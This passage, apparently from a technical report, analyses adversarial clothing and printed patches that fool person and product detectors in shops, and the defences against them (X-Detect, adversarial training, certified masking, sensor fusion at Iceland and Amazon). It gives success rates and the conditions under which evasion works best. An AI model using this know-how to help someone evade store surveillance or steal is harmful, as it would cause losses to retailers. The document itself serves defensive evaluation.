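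The random pattern had a larger effect in another study, which tested only thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that adversarial clothing hid people from YOLOv9 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. A random pattern hid them 27% of the time indoors, compared with 7% for ordinary clothes. The adversarial clothing worked less well from the side, perhaps because less of the pattern was visible.

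### Weckert's shirt

The artist Simon Weckert made *Digital Camouflage* (2026), a shirt with a blurry, colourful pattern, in response to a police trial of behaviour-detecting cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin. The shirt is a public demonstration of this research and builds on AdvTexture and the work of Zhou and colleagues.

In an interview for Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert described generating a pattern, measuring the detector's confidence that a person was present, adjusting the pattern and repeating. He believes that the colours produce strong responses in the network's early layers while the shapes break up the body's outline.

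Other work suggests that adversarial clothing can fool detectors in more than one way. When the AdvSerial researchers mapped which parts of a picture influenced the detector most, they found that one older pattern drew the detector's response towards the patch. Their own pattern spread the response out until it no longer followed the shape of a body. Weckert's explanation is closer to the first result, but Weckert was describing the design, not testing the mechanism.

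A reporter tried the shirt for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. The "person" box on the screen disappeared when the reporter held the shirt in front of their body and returned when they pulled it away. A shirt held this way lacks the folds of a worn garment and works much like the cardboard patch of 2019. The reporter doesn't mention holding up an ordinary shirt the same way, so it's unclear whether the box disappeared because of the pattern or because the shirt covered the body.

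Weckert makes more cautious claims than the headlines do. In a statement, the artist explains that the pattern was developed and tested on YOLO, that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that outsiders cannot check how a government system would react. Weckert also calls the shirt "not a tool for evading the police". The same uncertainty applies to a shop whose detector is unknown. The demonstration is evidence that a pattern can fool one familiar detector in front of an audience, but it provides no success rate.

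### Unknown models

A shopper rarely knows which detector a shop uses, so the results for transfer matter more than the headline figures. They vary enormously.

The 2019 T-shirt rarely worked against a detector it wasn't designed for. In digital tests, shirts designed for YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, or the reverse, succeeded 10 to 13% of the time, about the same as the older patch. Modelling the folds in the fabric had made the shirt more effective only against the detector it was designed for.

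Newer clothing often works better against detectors it wasn't designed for. Real garments that Zhou and colleagues designed using YOLOv3 hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of frames and from the transformer-based D-DETR in 63%. In digital images, an AdvTiles pattern made for YOLOv8 succeeded 97% of the time against the detector FCOS and 63% against the much newer YOLO26.

Other patterns can fail almost completely against detectors they were not made for. When Zhu and colleagues tested patterns made for three detectors that combine visible and thermal images on YOLOv11, the patterns succeeded at most 1% of the time. An AdvSerial pattern made for YOLOv2 reduced the share of people that YOLOv8 found to 64%, but YOLOv12 still found 92%.

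Designing a pattern against several detectors at once helps it work on detectors left out of the design. When Zhu and colleagues did this, success rates in digital tests on four such detectors ranged from 76% to 99%. But all the detectors were published research models. A supplier may train its detector further on footage from shops, and none of these studies tested that case.

### Ceilings, crowds and partial views

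Shop cameras often hang from the ceiling, where one camera can see the same shirt from very different angles as its wearer walks down an aisle. For example, if a camera is 3 m above the floor and a shopper's chest is at 1.3 m, the camera views the chest from about 60° above horizontal when the shopper is 1 m away, measured along the floor. The angle is about 30° at 3 m and 16° at 6 m.

The AdvSerial paper recommends cameras that look down at more than 45°, because the head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. Its own simulation gives this advice only limited support, since the attack succeeded almost every time up to 60° and fell to about 57% only when the camera was nearly overhead. Zhou and colleagues also measured a high success rate from 2.5 to 3 m, which suggests that raising the camera gives little protection by itself. AdvTiles was tested only up to 30°, where its success rate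 had already fallen from 98.8% to 88.9%.

A second camera with an overlapping view may help more. In physical tests of the AdvSerial clothing on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the attack's success rate was high from most directions but close to zero from a few directions behind the wearer. A camera covering one of those directions could detect a person the first camera missed. The benefit would be smaller for clothing that works equally well from all sides. The shop's software would also have to combine the two views.

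The busy background of a crowded scene seems to have little effect on the attack. Xu and colleagues got 73% success in a busy office and 54% at a crossroads, and they explain that the pattern acts directly on the candidate boxes around its wearer. But people and objects in front of the wearer can cover the pattern, and in another test the attack failed when a hand covered enough of the T-shirt. A trolley, a display or another shopper could do the same, although each would also make the person harder to detect in ordinary clothes. Long and colleagues show an example in a crowded shopping centre but give no success rate, so it doesn't settle how these effects balance.

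Movement also affects how well the clothing works. In ten videos of the AdvSerial clothing, YOLOv5 found the wearer in 9% of cases when they stood still, 29% when they swung their arms and 36% when they walked. Moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that it doesn't reach.

That difference can have a large effect on tracking. Suppose a tracker starts a new track after three detections in a row, the camera records 25 frames a second, and frames are independent. At a detection rate of 36%, the tracker would start tracking the person after 1.3 seconds on average. At 9%, it would take more than a minute. Real detection errors cluster, so the true times could be very different. Even excellent clothing might hide a shopper standing at a shelf and then fail as they walk away, though by then it may be too late to detect a theft at the shelf.

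### Clothes that people notice

A garment that hides its wearer from the detector can still attract people's attention. Staff might remember a shopper in a loud matching shirt, trousers and hat far better than one in a grey jumper. The camera also keeps recording when the detector fails, and the outfit would make the shopper easier to find in the footage later.

Designers have tried to avoid this problem, but the resulting patterns sometimes hide people less well. In the AdvSerial physical tests, the detector still found people wearing an older, natural-looking pattern 73 to 89% of the time. AdvTiles suggests that this trade-off is weakening, since its camouflage worked as well against YOLOv5 as the strongest repeated patterns. Camouflage from neck to ankle may still stand out in a supermarket.

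The heated shirt is a black T-shirt that avoids attention until it is switched on, but then a bright pattern appears over a minute. Its dye starts to clear at about 28°C, so a hot day might reveal the pattern without the heating pads. The four recent garment papers report how detectors respond to the clothing, but not how staff would. In a staffed shop, an employee noticing the clothing is one of the most likely ways for the attack to fail.

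## Smart shopping carts and defences against patches

A shop can also protect the models instead of relying on staff to notice strange clothing. One such defence, X-Detect, is designed for shopping carts that recognise products by camera. In tests on a real cart, it detected 75 to 92% of successful patch attacks with few or no false alarms. Defences for person detectors have been less effective, and in 2025 a single outfit defeated nine of them.

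### Two checks on the product in the cart

Attaching cameras to a cart requires fewer changes to a shop than installing a full cashierless system. An object detector identifies each product as the customer puts it in the cart. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) considers a customer who uses a patch to make the detector identify an expensive product as a cheap one, such as a bottle of wine as a carton of milk.

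An attacker optimises a patch for one task, object detection, and for images prepared in a particular way. X-Detect changes the task and the image, then compares the results with the detector's original output, because a mismatch suggests that a patch is present.

The matching check first uses a model to cut the product out of the picture. SIFT, an older image-matching method, then finds distinctive points on the product and counts how many match points in stored pictures. X-Detect stores ten pictures of each product, takes the seven with the most matches across all products, and chooses the product that most of them show. If the detector labels the product as milk but five of the seven pictures show wine, the check raises an alarm. A shop can add a new product by storing pictures of it, without retraining this check.

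The alteration check runs the cart's own detector on blurred, sharpened, darkened, noisy and slightly restyled versions of the picture. X-Detect then adds up the probabilities for each product across these versions. Suppose the detector gives milk 0.7 and wine 0.2 on the original picture, but the totals over five altered versions are 1.6 for milk and 2.9 for wine. The check raises an alarm because the most likely product has changed from milk to wine.

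Hofman and colleagues combined the checks in two ways. The summed version adds the probabilities from both. The two-step version runs the alteration check first and runs the matching check only if the first raises an alarm. Either way, staff can see the matched points or altered pictures behind an alarm, which may help them avoid accusing an honest customer.

### Detection rates and false alarms

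For the physical test, Hofman and colleagues fitted a cart with two webcams and trained detectors on 20 supermarket products. They made 17 patches and recorded 1,700 videos of expensive products being put into the cart with patches on them. They also recorded 1,700 videos without patches.

The five attack scenarios differed in what the attacker knew. This table covers the four in which the attacker didn't know about X-Detect. The last four columns give the share of successful attacks that X-Detect caught.

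| What the attacker knows about the detector | Attacks that fooled the detector | Matching check | Alteration check | Summed version | Two-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 98% | 89% | 92% | 88% |
| Its design, but not its weights | 74% | 98% | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Only the general type | 33% | 94% | 74% | 85% | 76% |
| Nothing | 28% | 95% | 77% | 85% | 75% |

Attackers with less knowledge fooled the detector less often, but X-Detect also caught a smaller share of the attacks that worked. With full knowledge, 80% of attacks fooled the detector and 12% of those escaped the two-step version of X-Detect, so about 10% of attacks got past both. With no knowledge, the rates were 28% and 25%, so 7% got past both. X-Detect therefore greatly reduced the advantage of knowing the detector.

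The 80% is far above the 10% that Na and colleagues measured for patches meant to turn one product into another. The attacks on the cart had an easier goal, because some of them could succeed by passing a product off as any of several cheap ones. Hofman and colleagues also left out hiding attacks, which worked best on Na and colleagues' shelf. Every attack they scored still left a box around the product, so X-Detect had the detector output it needs for its comparison.

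Two earlier defences did much worse on the cart. Ad-YOLO, which trains the detector to recognise patches as an extra kind of object, caught 10 to 13% of the attacks. SAC, which uses a separate model to find and erase patches, caught 37 to 45% but also flagged 32 to 42% of the ordinary videos.

X-Detect's individual checks raise many false alarms too. The matching check flagged about 30% of ordinary videos and the alteration check flagged 7%. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same ordinary video about 2% of the time (0.30 × 0.07), which is why combining them reduces false alarms so much.

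Hofman and colleagues' main result is no false alarms, which both combined versions achieved in three of the four scenarios. But in the scenario where the attacker knew nothing, the summed version flagged 4% of ordinary videos and the two-step version 2%. The rates rose because this scenario used different detectors, including YOLOv3, since the attacker's knowledge can't affect a video without an attack. A shop with one of those detectors might therefore get false alarms at these rates from the first day.

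Even a 2% false alarm rate is high when the system checks every item. A customer who buys 20 products would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and at 4% the chance would be 56%. Even where the tests found no false alarms in 1,700 videos, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.18% (3 ÷ 1,700, the usual 95% limit). That would mean about 35 false alarms a day in a shop where customers put 20,000 items into carts daily. The uncertainty is larger still because the videos show only 20 products in one cart. Patch attacks are presumably very rare, so most alarms could be false, as with the theft alerts in the earlier example.

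Hofman and colleagues argue that a thief who repeats the attack is much more likely to get caught. If the two-step version misses 12% of attacks, and each miss is independent, three patched products would all go undetected only 0.2% of the time. But a patch that goes undetected once may well go undetected again on the same product under the same camera.

X-Detect takes about 0.4 seconds per video, which is fast enough to respond while the customer is still at the shelf. The two-step version saves time because it usually skips the matching check.

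### Attacks designed for the defence

In the fifth scenario, the attacker knew how X-Detect worked. Hofman and colleagues designed one adaptive attack against each of X-Detect's two checks and one against both. With X-Detect's real settings, the optimisation failed to produce a working patch, so they relaxed the settings. The resulting attacks fooled the cart's detector 99%, 89% and 53% of the time, and the combined versions of X-Detect caught 90 to 96% of the successful attacks.

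These results look too good, probably because the adaptive attacks, which were designed to beat the defence, were weak. The matching check caught 98% of ordinary attacks by an attacker who knew the detector fully, but 100% of the adaptive attacks. The summed version caught 92% of the ordinary attacks and 92 to 96% of the adaptive ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use an ordinary patch instead, so a well-made adaptive attack should be at least as hard to catch as an ordinary one.

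The attacks tested against X-Detect may have been weak because its matching check counts matching points. A count changes in jumps, so an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. As with the rounding defence for pose data, this is weak protection on its own, so X-Detect could score below 90% against a determined attacker.

### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, ran a more demanding test. They optimised the pattern for a shirt and trousers against three versions of the person detector Faster R-CNN, one without a defence and two with different defences. They then tested the outfit on those two defences and seven others.

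Two actors wore the outfit and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful if the detector found no person in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. Without a defence, the outfit succeeded in 96.06% of images according to the paper's abstract and 96.09% according to its results table.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% |
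| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on attacked pictures | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Suppresses areas with unusually dense detail | 69.5% |
| UDF | Puts a specially trained frame around the picture | 81.3% |
| LGS | Weakens areas with sharp changes in brightness | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Finds areas with dense detail and paints over them | 87.5% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals inside the network | 94.5% |
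| SAC | Finds patches and removes them | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a different model | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals inside the network | 98.4% |

Every rate is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests the test used 128 images. With so few images of only two people, small differences between the defences mean little. But even at the lowest rate, 64.84%, the defence clearly failed, and from the front the outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against all nine defences.

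Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to beat the defence itself, because other attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Clothes designed for the undefended detector hid their wearers from the adversarially trained detector in only 5.5% of images, but clothes designed for the adversarially trained detector hid them in 76.6%.

Most of these defences were meant for small patches, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of patch size. The usual test patch has sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box, so it covers about 13% of a box three times as tall as it is wide. Against patches of this size, FNC raised the detector's average precision on people from 37 to at least 53 out of 100. An adaptive patch 1.5 times as wide and tall, which would cover 30% of the same box, removed the whole benefit.

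FNC limits the signal's strength at each point in the network, but a larger pattern affects more points, and the limited effects can add up, as they did in the toy avocado classifier.

Patch finders look for a compact area that stands out from its surroundings, and an outfit covered in the same pattern has no such area. Attack success rates with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as without a defence, so these two apparently had no effect. Even if a finder located the pattern perfectly, removing it would also remove most of the person, leaving little more than a head, hands and feet for the detector to recognise.

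### Finding and removing patches

Patch finders do much better against the patches they were designed for. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patches. The patches reduced the detectors' average precision to 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't resemble ordinary pictures.

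Another defence, PAD, did almost as well but took about 32 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 seconds for NutNet. To process the 90 frames a second from the RetailS shop's cameras, PAD would need nearly 2,900 of the test computers, while NutNet would need seven. PAD also misclassified people as patches in the physical tests, which would make a person detector worse at detecting ordinary shoppers.

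Some large failures don't show in the average. With patches that looked like ordinary pictures, the undefended detectors had an average precision of about 73, and SAC didn't improve it. These patches are harder to find, but they are much weaker attacks.

How well a patch finder works depends heavily on its training data. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, its average precision against one pattern rose from 4 to 71, even though the collection didn't include that pattern. Some earlier failures therefore came from narrow training rather than the basic idea. But a shop that retrains its patch finder still faces attackers who optimise against the new version.

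Adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, but PAD resisted them fairly well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large, complex model, which makes it hard to optimise a patch against. PAD, like X-Detect, may therefore still fail against a different attack method.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures with the correct labels to the detector's training data, in the hope that the detector learns to find a person whatever pattern they wear. The method adds no step when the system is running, so it doesn't slow the cameras down.

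Early versions of adversarial training used faint noise spread over the whole picture. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined that noise with small, strong patches, placed where they would disrupt the detector most. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, instead blurred suspicious areas before passing the picture to a detector trained on faint noise.

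The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN for finding people. The attacks are digital and adaptive.

| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Blurring and training on faint noise | 96.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

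This is real progress, since Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested ten defences that didn't use adversarial training, and none scored above 6 against either kind of clothing. Still, a detector that scores 55 against camouflage misses many people it would normally find.

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing, with scores of 1.6 and 0.8. Adding faint noise over the whole picture raised them to 24.9 and 19.5. Larger training patches didn't help. In one comparison, doubling their width and height cut the score against AdvTexture from 51 to 25. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that large patches cover so much of a person that the detector has too little left to learn from.

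The blurring defence checks for strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels, then between larger and larger blocks. An attacker can avoid the blur with a low-contrast pattern, but the researchers argue that such a pattern must be faint, and the detector has trained on faint changes. However, they prove only that a faint change produces little contrast, not that a low-contrast change must be faint. Turning a black shirt an even grey, for example, changes every pixel a lot but creates almost no contrast within the shirt. The defence may still work well without a guarantee, since the low-contrast attack they tried was weaker than their strongest one, leaving the combined defence at 92.7 instead of 88.0.

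The combined defence also scored 100 on videos of real adversarial clothing. But those clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, and training on faint noise alone gave scores of 99 and 100. Given the rise from 5.5% to 76.6% in the 2025 test, the perfect score is weak evidence that the defence would work against new designs.

The full version of the blurring defence processes each image several times, which raises the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, so the RetailS shop would need about five of the test graphics cards instead of two. The loss of accuracy depends on the detector. Faster R-CNN lost almost nothing on ordinary pictures of people, but the adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored only about 65 on them. The researchers had to replace part of YOLOv8's network to get even that score, because the original lost too much accuracy. Nearly all shoppers wear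 ordinary clothes, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures could cause more missed people than adversarial clothing does.

Repeated training doesn't fully protect detectors either. In the YOLOv10 tests in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, each round of training helped, but the next round of patches still impaired detection.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that the proof also covers adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limits are the most important part of the claim because the proof doesn't apply outside them.

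PatchCleanser, a leading defence for image classifiers, guarantees that if a picture passes its test, one square patch covering up to 2% of the pixels can't change the answer, wherever it is and whatever it shows. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a patch of about 32 by 32. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 84.8% to 83.9%, and 62.1% of the pictures received the guarantee. The classifier labelled about another 22% correctly without the guarantee, so an attack on those pictures might or might not work.

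PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with masks, arranged so that wherever a patch of the permitted size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. A clean picture passes the test if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of these masks.

If an attacker adds a patch to that picture, one of the masks, M, will hide it completely. With M in place, the classifier gives the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change it, because the test has already covered all those pairs. Another mask might leave the patch visible and produce a wrong label, but adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label. PatchCleanser accepts a disputed label only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it rejects the wrong label.

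The test starts from a clean picture, which a shop may not have. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture in which a patch has already changed the classifier's answer. Those methods require every masked version to get the same label as the unmasked picture, and hiding a successful patch changes the label. They may still recover the right answer, but without a guarantee that it is right.

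MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, it certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet pictures and 24.8% of successfully attacked ones. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 81.3%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. That might be fast enough for one product in a cart, but it is far too slow for continuous video.

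CertMask needs fewer masked pictures than PatchCleanser, and Lyu and colleagues report that it certified 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against the same 2% patch. However, its voting rule may not always identify the correct label. A fixed number of masks, say six, hides each possible patch, so the correct label should appear at least six times. When the labels disagree, CertMask accepts one that appears exactly six times. But a patch might also produce a wrong label exactly six times, and the rule as described doesn't resolve the tie, so PatchCleanser's lower figure is a safer guide.

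Certificates for object detectors are less developed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch per person on YOLOv3, two certified defences reached an average precision of about 69, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87. The certified methods also need a limit on the size and number of patches. They offer little protection against adversarial clothing, because a mask large enough to hide the whole outfit would hide most of the person.

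*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies certified detection, which guarantees a warning about a harmful patch but not a correct label. This weaker guarantee may be enough for a smart cart, which could respond to a warning by asking the customer to scan the product. A basic version of certified detection warns whenever masking part of the image changes the label. Masking the brand name on an honest customer's bottle can also change the label and cause a false alarm.

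## Shops in operation: what stands behind the model

A smart cart can prompt the customer to scan a product when the camera's result looks doubtful, so that it doesn't rely on the camera alone. Working shops have other backups, including shelf scales, tills, exit gates and staff. Such backups limit the damage from a fooled model only if they respond to something the attack doesn't change.

Two commercial systems differ in what stands behind the model. The British supermarket chain Iceland uses software from the company SAI to analyse its security camera video and alert staff. Amazon's Just Walk Out, which bills customers in shops without cashiers, combines cameras with weight sensors and other equipment.

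### Iceland's 80%

Iceland, a supermarket chain with more than 1,000 UK shops, estimated in 2025 that theft cost it about £20 million a year. SAI's software uses a vision-language model and runs on the cameras Iceland already had. At checkouts, it looks for missed scans, partial payment and people leaving without paying. In the aisles, it looks for people who hide products, eat them before paying or sweep many off a shelf at once. It then sends pictures of the person, along with their location in the shop, to staff.

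Staff receive the alert within eight seconds, according to the August 2026 announcement in The Retail Bulletin, *Iceland partners with SAI, leveraging its AI Visual Language Model*. But the eight seconds start when the suspicious activity is confirmed, not when it happens. The companies don't explain who or what confirms it, so the figure isn't comparable with the 20 seconds that Yao and colleagues measured from end to end.

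The announcement also says the software helped cut losses by 80%, a figure The Grocer attributes to SAI. The companies don't disclose who measured the fall, over what period or against what baseline, and they mention no outside audit. It's also unclear whether "loss" means theft alone or all shrink, the trade's word for stock lost to theft, damage or error. According to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *SAI Group to unveil SAI One during Retail Technology Show 2026* (2026), SAI's typical result in April 2026 was a 50% cut in "live theft instances", a measure that appears to count incidents rather than money.

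Reports disagree about how many shops have the software. The Grocer reports about 200, with more to follow, while Retail Systems' *Iceland reduces retail losses by 80 per cent using computer vision* gives the number as over 1,000. The lower number is probably right, because the announcement gives "over 1,000" as the size of the whole chain.

Andy Edwards, Iceland's head of loss prevention, said that SAI was helping to improve the chain's worst 100 shops, which account for about a third of its shrink. If the 80% fall applied only to those shops, the chain's total shrink would fall by about 27%. Shops chosen after an unusually bad year tend to improve on their own. If a shop that normally loses £20,000 a year loses £30,000 and then gets the software, a return to £20,000 would look like a one-third cut. This effect could explain part of an 80% fall, but not all of it.

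If the software is in only 200 shops, Iceland could run a much better test by comparing them with similar shops that don't have it yet, but the companies report no such comparison. The national trend, at least, explains little, since shoplifting had fallen by only 4% in a year.

The announcement also gives a 90% response rate to alerts, which allows a rough check on the 80%. If staff can prevent a loss only by responding to an alert, the software would have to detect at least 89% of losses (0.80 ÷ 0.90), and staff would have to prevent the loss every time they responded. Yagersew's system, which detected 51 of 86 acted thefts, could prevent at most 53% of losses at the same response rate. SAI's model may be much better, but if the 80% is accurate, it probably also reflects people who stopped trying to steal there. Edwards said that Iceland wanted to be "the second choice on the High Street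 to steal from", which suggests that some thieves would go elsewhere. An attack that fools the model doesn't remove this deterrent as long as most thieves believe that the cameras work.

False alerts fell by half, but the companies don't reveal how many remain. In the invented shop described earlier, with 30 true alerts and 995 false ones, halving the false alerts would raise the share of correct alerts from one in 34 to about one in 18.

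As described, SAI's alarms in the aisles, at the checkouts and at the entrances all depend on video, so an attack that works on one may work on the others. Till records are a separate source of information, but they don't always help. To detect a missed scan, the software compares the products on video with those on the bill. If it overlooks a product that the customer also hasn't scanned, the two records match. A weighted shelf would have recorded the product's removal. Iceland had tried weighted shelves before it chose SAI, but wanted something "more proactive".

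### How Just Walk Out works out who took what

Just Walk Out has no cashier's till, so it has to work out the whole bill from sensors. Amazon opened the first shop with the system in Seattle in 2018. A customer usually taps a card at the entrance, and the system assigns them a temporary code. Software adds products to a virtual basket as the customer takes them from the shelves, removes any they put back, and charges the card when they leave.

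The system gets much of its information from overhead cameras, but it also uses a 3D map of the shop, the product catalogue and, on some shelves, weight sensors. In a 2024 article about its test laboratory, Amazon calls these sensors "another crucial component", particularly for sweets, chewing gum and other small products that a camera may not capture clearly.

The original software first processed the customer's movement and location, then what they picked up, then how many items they took. According to Convenience Store News' *Amazon Unveils Next Evolution of Just Walk Out Technology*, an obscured camera could delay the result and lead to manual retraining of the model. In 2024, Amazon introduced a transformer that processes all the sensor data together and learns which inputs matter most in each situation. When a large bag blocks the camera's view of a shelf, for example, the model can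 rely more on weight readings from the shelf.

Na and colleagues write, without citing a source, that Amazon replaced depth cameras and load cells (weight sensors) with ordinary colour cameras in 2023 to save money. Amazon's own descriptions contradict the part about load cells. The 2024 laboratory article mentions weight sensors, and Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*, which includes sales data up to May 2025, still lists them for small items.

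The change that Amazon dates to 2023 was the addition of lanes that read radio tags on products. Amazon's descriptions don't make clear whether it also removed depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour. Some shops may have fewer sensors than others, because Amazon lets retailers choose the mix of sensors. Na and colleagues' test shelf is therefore a fair model of a shop that relies on cameras alone, but not of Just Walk Out in general.

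### When the shelf and the camera disagree

Suppose a shelf's scale shows a loss of 330 grams while the camera system reports that nobody took anything. One of the two must be wrong. If only one product on the shelf weighs about 330 grams, such as a small bottle of juice, the weight change also indicates what is missing.

Engineers call the combination of different sensors' readings sensor fusion. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the calculation is short:

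odds that the customer took the bottle = odds before the readings × camera ratio × scale ratio

Each ratio compares how likely a reading is if the customer took the bottle with how likely it is if they didn't. In an example with invented numbers, half the customers who reach into the shelf take a bottle, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The camera system reports "nothing taken" for 5% of the customers who take one and 99% of those who don't, a ratio of about 0.05. The scale shows a loss of 330 grams for 95% of those who take one and 0.1% of those who don't, a ratio of 950. The final odds are about 48 to 1, or a 98% chance that the customer took the bottle.

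The mismatch can also reveal that something is wrong with the cameras. With these numbers, it would happen on about 2.4% of ordinary visits to the shelf, but on 33% of visits where a patch was present, if the patch hid the bottle from the camera system 70% of the time. A shop that counted mismatches could detect the change without knowing what the patch looked like.

A more accurate camera system can make the shop easier to fool. Suppose the system misses only one bottle in 10,000 in ordinary use, and the shop uses that figure in the calculation. The camera ratio becomes about 0.0001, and the same mismatch now gives only a 9% chance that the customer took the bottle. The shop's software therefore favors the camera reading over the scale and doesn't charge for it. The calculation is right for ordinary customers but badly wrong under attack, when the true miss rate is 70%. A shop could reduce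 this risk by limiting how far any one sensor can outweigh the others.

Amazon's transformer learns from data how much weight to give each sensor, so it could have the same problem. It may learn from obstructed views to rely on the scale when the picture is poor. But an adversarial patch can cause a wrong answer even when the picture is clear, and a model that has rarely seen this happen may keep relying on the camera. Amazon's descriptions of the system include no results for such attacks.

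A scale can also show that a bottle has gone, but not which of two people at the shelf took it. If a patch hides the bottle from the cameras, the shop still has a likely customer to charge, but if clothing hides the person, the shop could have a missing bottle and nobody to charge. The entrance gate might help, since it records that someone came in, but only if the software compares the number of people who entered with the number it is tracking.

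### When checks fail together

Independent checks work well together because their miss rates multiply. Na and colleagues' printed patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames. Suppose the cameras missed whole thefts at that same rate, an assumption that favors the attacker, and a scale independently missed 5% of thefts. About 3.5% of thefts would then get past both.

Multiplication no longer works if one cause can disable both checks. The cause could be a network fault that cuts off the cameras and the scales, or billing software that ignores the scale whenever the camera system is confident. If it occurs in a fraction c of cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates the rest of the time, then:

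chance that both miss = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

The table uses a shared failure in 10% of cases and adds a third check that otherwise misses 20% of thefts.

| Checks | Thefts missed if the checks are independent | Thefts missed with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 69% | 72% |
| Cameras and scale | 3.5% | 13% |
| Cameras, scale and third check | 0.7% | 11% |

The shop can't get below 10% by adding checks unless it fixes the shared failure or finds a check that the failure doesn't affect. Two cameras feeding the same model may add little protection against a pattern that fools the model from both directions. A scale is more likely to fail independently, because a printed pattern doesn't change a bottle's weight.

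These figures assume that the shop acts if any one check detects the theft. Under that rule, false alarms also add up. If two independent checks wrongly flag 1% and 2% of honest customers, together they flag about 3%. X-Detect's two-step version required both checks to agree, which reduced false alarms but let more attacks through.

### People behind the cameras

A person watching the video could provide a different kind of check, since people can usually recognise a juice bottle with a strange sticker on it. Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (April 2024) described a viral claim from Gizmodo that Amazon's system "relied on more than 1,000 people in India watching and labeling videos". According to Gizmodo, this work kept the bills accurate.

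In a reply, Amazon confirmed that staff label shopping data to improve the models, but denied that the system depends on people watching remotely. It said that software produces the receipts and that staff don't watch live video of shoppers to generate them. This leaves open whether staff ever check a recording before the receipt goes out, a review that could stop an attack from affecting the bill.

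Human review would protect the shop only if the right recordings reached a reviewer. Suppose a shop sends its reviewers the 5% of purchases about which its model is least certain. This selection depends on the model under attack, so if a hiding attack succeeds and the model detects no purchase, nobody reviews the recording, however good the reviewers are. If an unexplained loss of weight triggers the review instead, a reviewer receives the recording even when the camera system is confidently wrong.

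Labelling can help later even if it doesn't correct the original bill. The next version of the model can learn from a recording of an attack, but staff first have to find the recording and label it correctly. The pose-based system of Yao and colleagues lacks this advantage because it retrains without human labels.

### Just Walk Out in late 2026

Amazon has largely stopped using Just Walk Out in its own shops while selling it to a growing number of other companies. At the peak, 27 of its 44 Amazon Fresh grocery shops had the system. In April 2024, Amazon decided to replace it there with the Dash Cart, a smart shopping cart. Early versions of the cart recognised products by camera. Newer ones have fewer cameras, and customers hold each product in front of scanners that can read its barcode, according to Fortune (2024). A scanned barcode identifies the product without relying on how the rest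 of the packaging looks, which a product detector has to interpret.

Amazon explained the change by saying that people doing a large weekly shop want to see a running total. Large baskets are also harder to bill correctly. If a system gets each product right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a bill for two products is correct 98% of the time, but a bill for 30 products only 74%. In an article about its 2025 expansion, Amazon reported 36.7 million items in 17.7 million visits over a year, or about two items per visit.

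In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all 72 of its Go and Fresh shops (Nawrocki, 2026, *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*). It kept its Just Walk Out system in break rooms at more than 40 of its North American warehouses (Vending Connection, *Company to Close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh Physical Stores*). Other companies use the system in more than 375 places, including stadiums, hospitals, airports and universities, up from about 85 when Amazon launched the radio-tag lanes. On 28 September 2026, 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced a new shop using the system at Lake Washington Institute of Technology, a college near Seattle.

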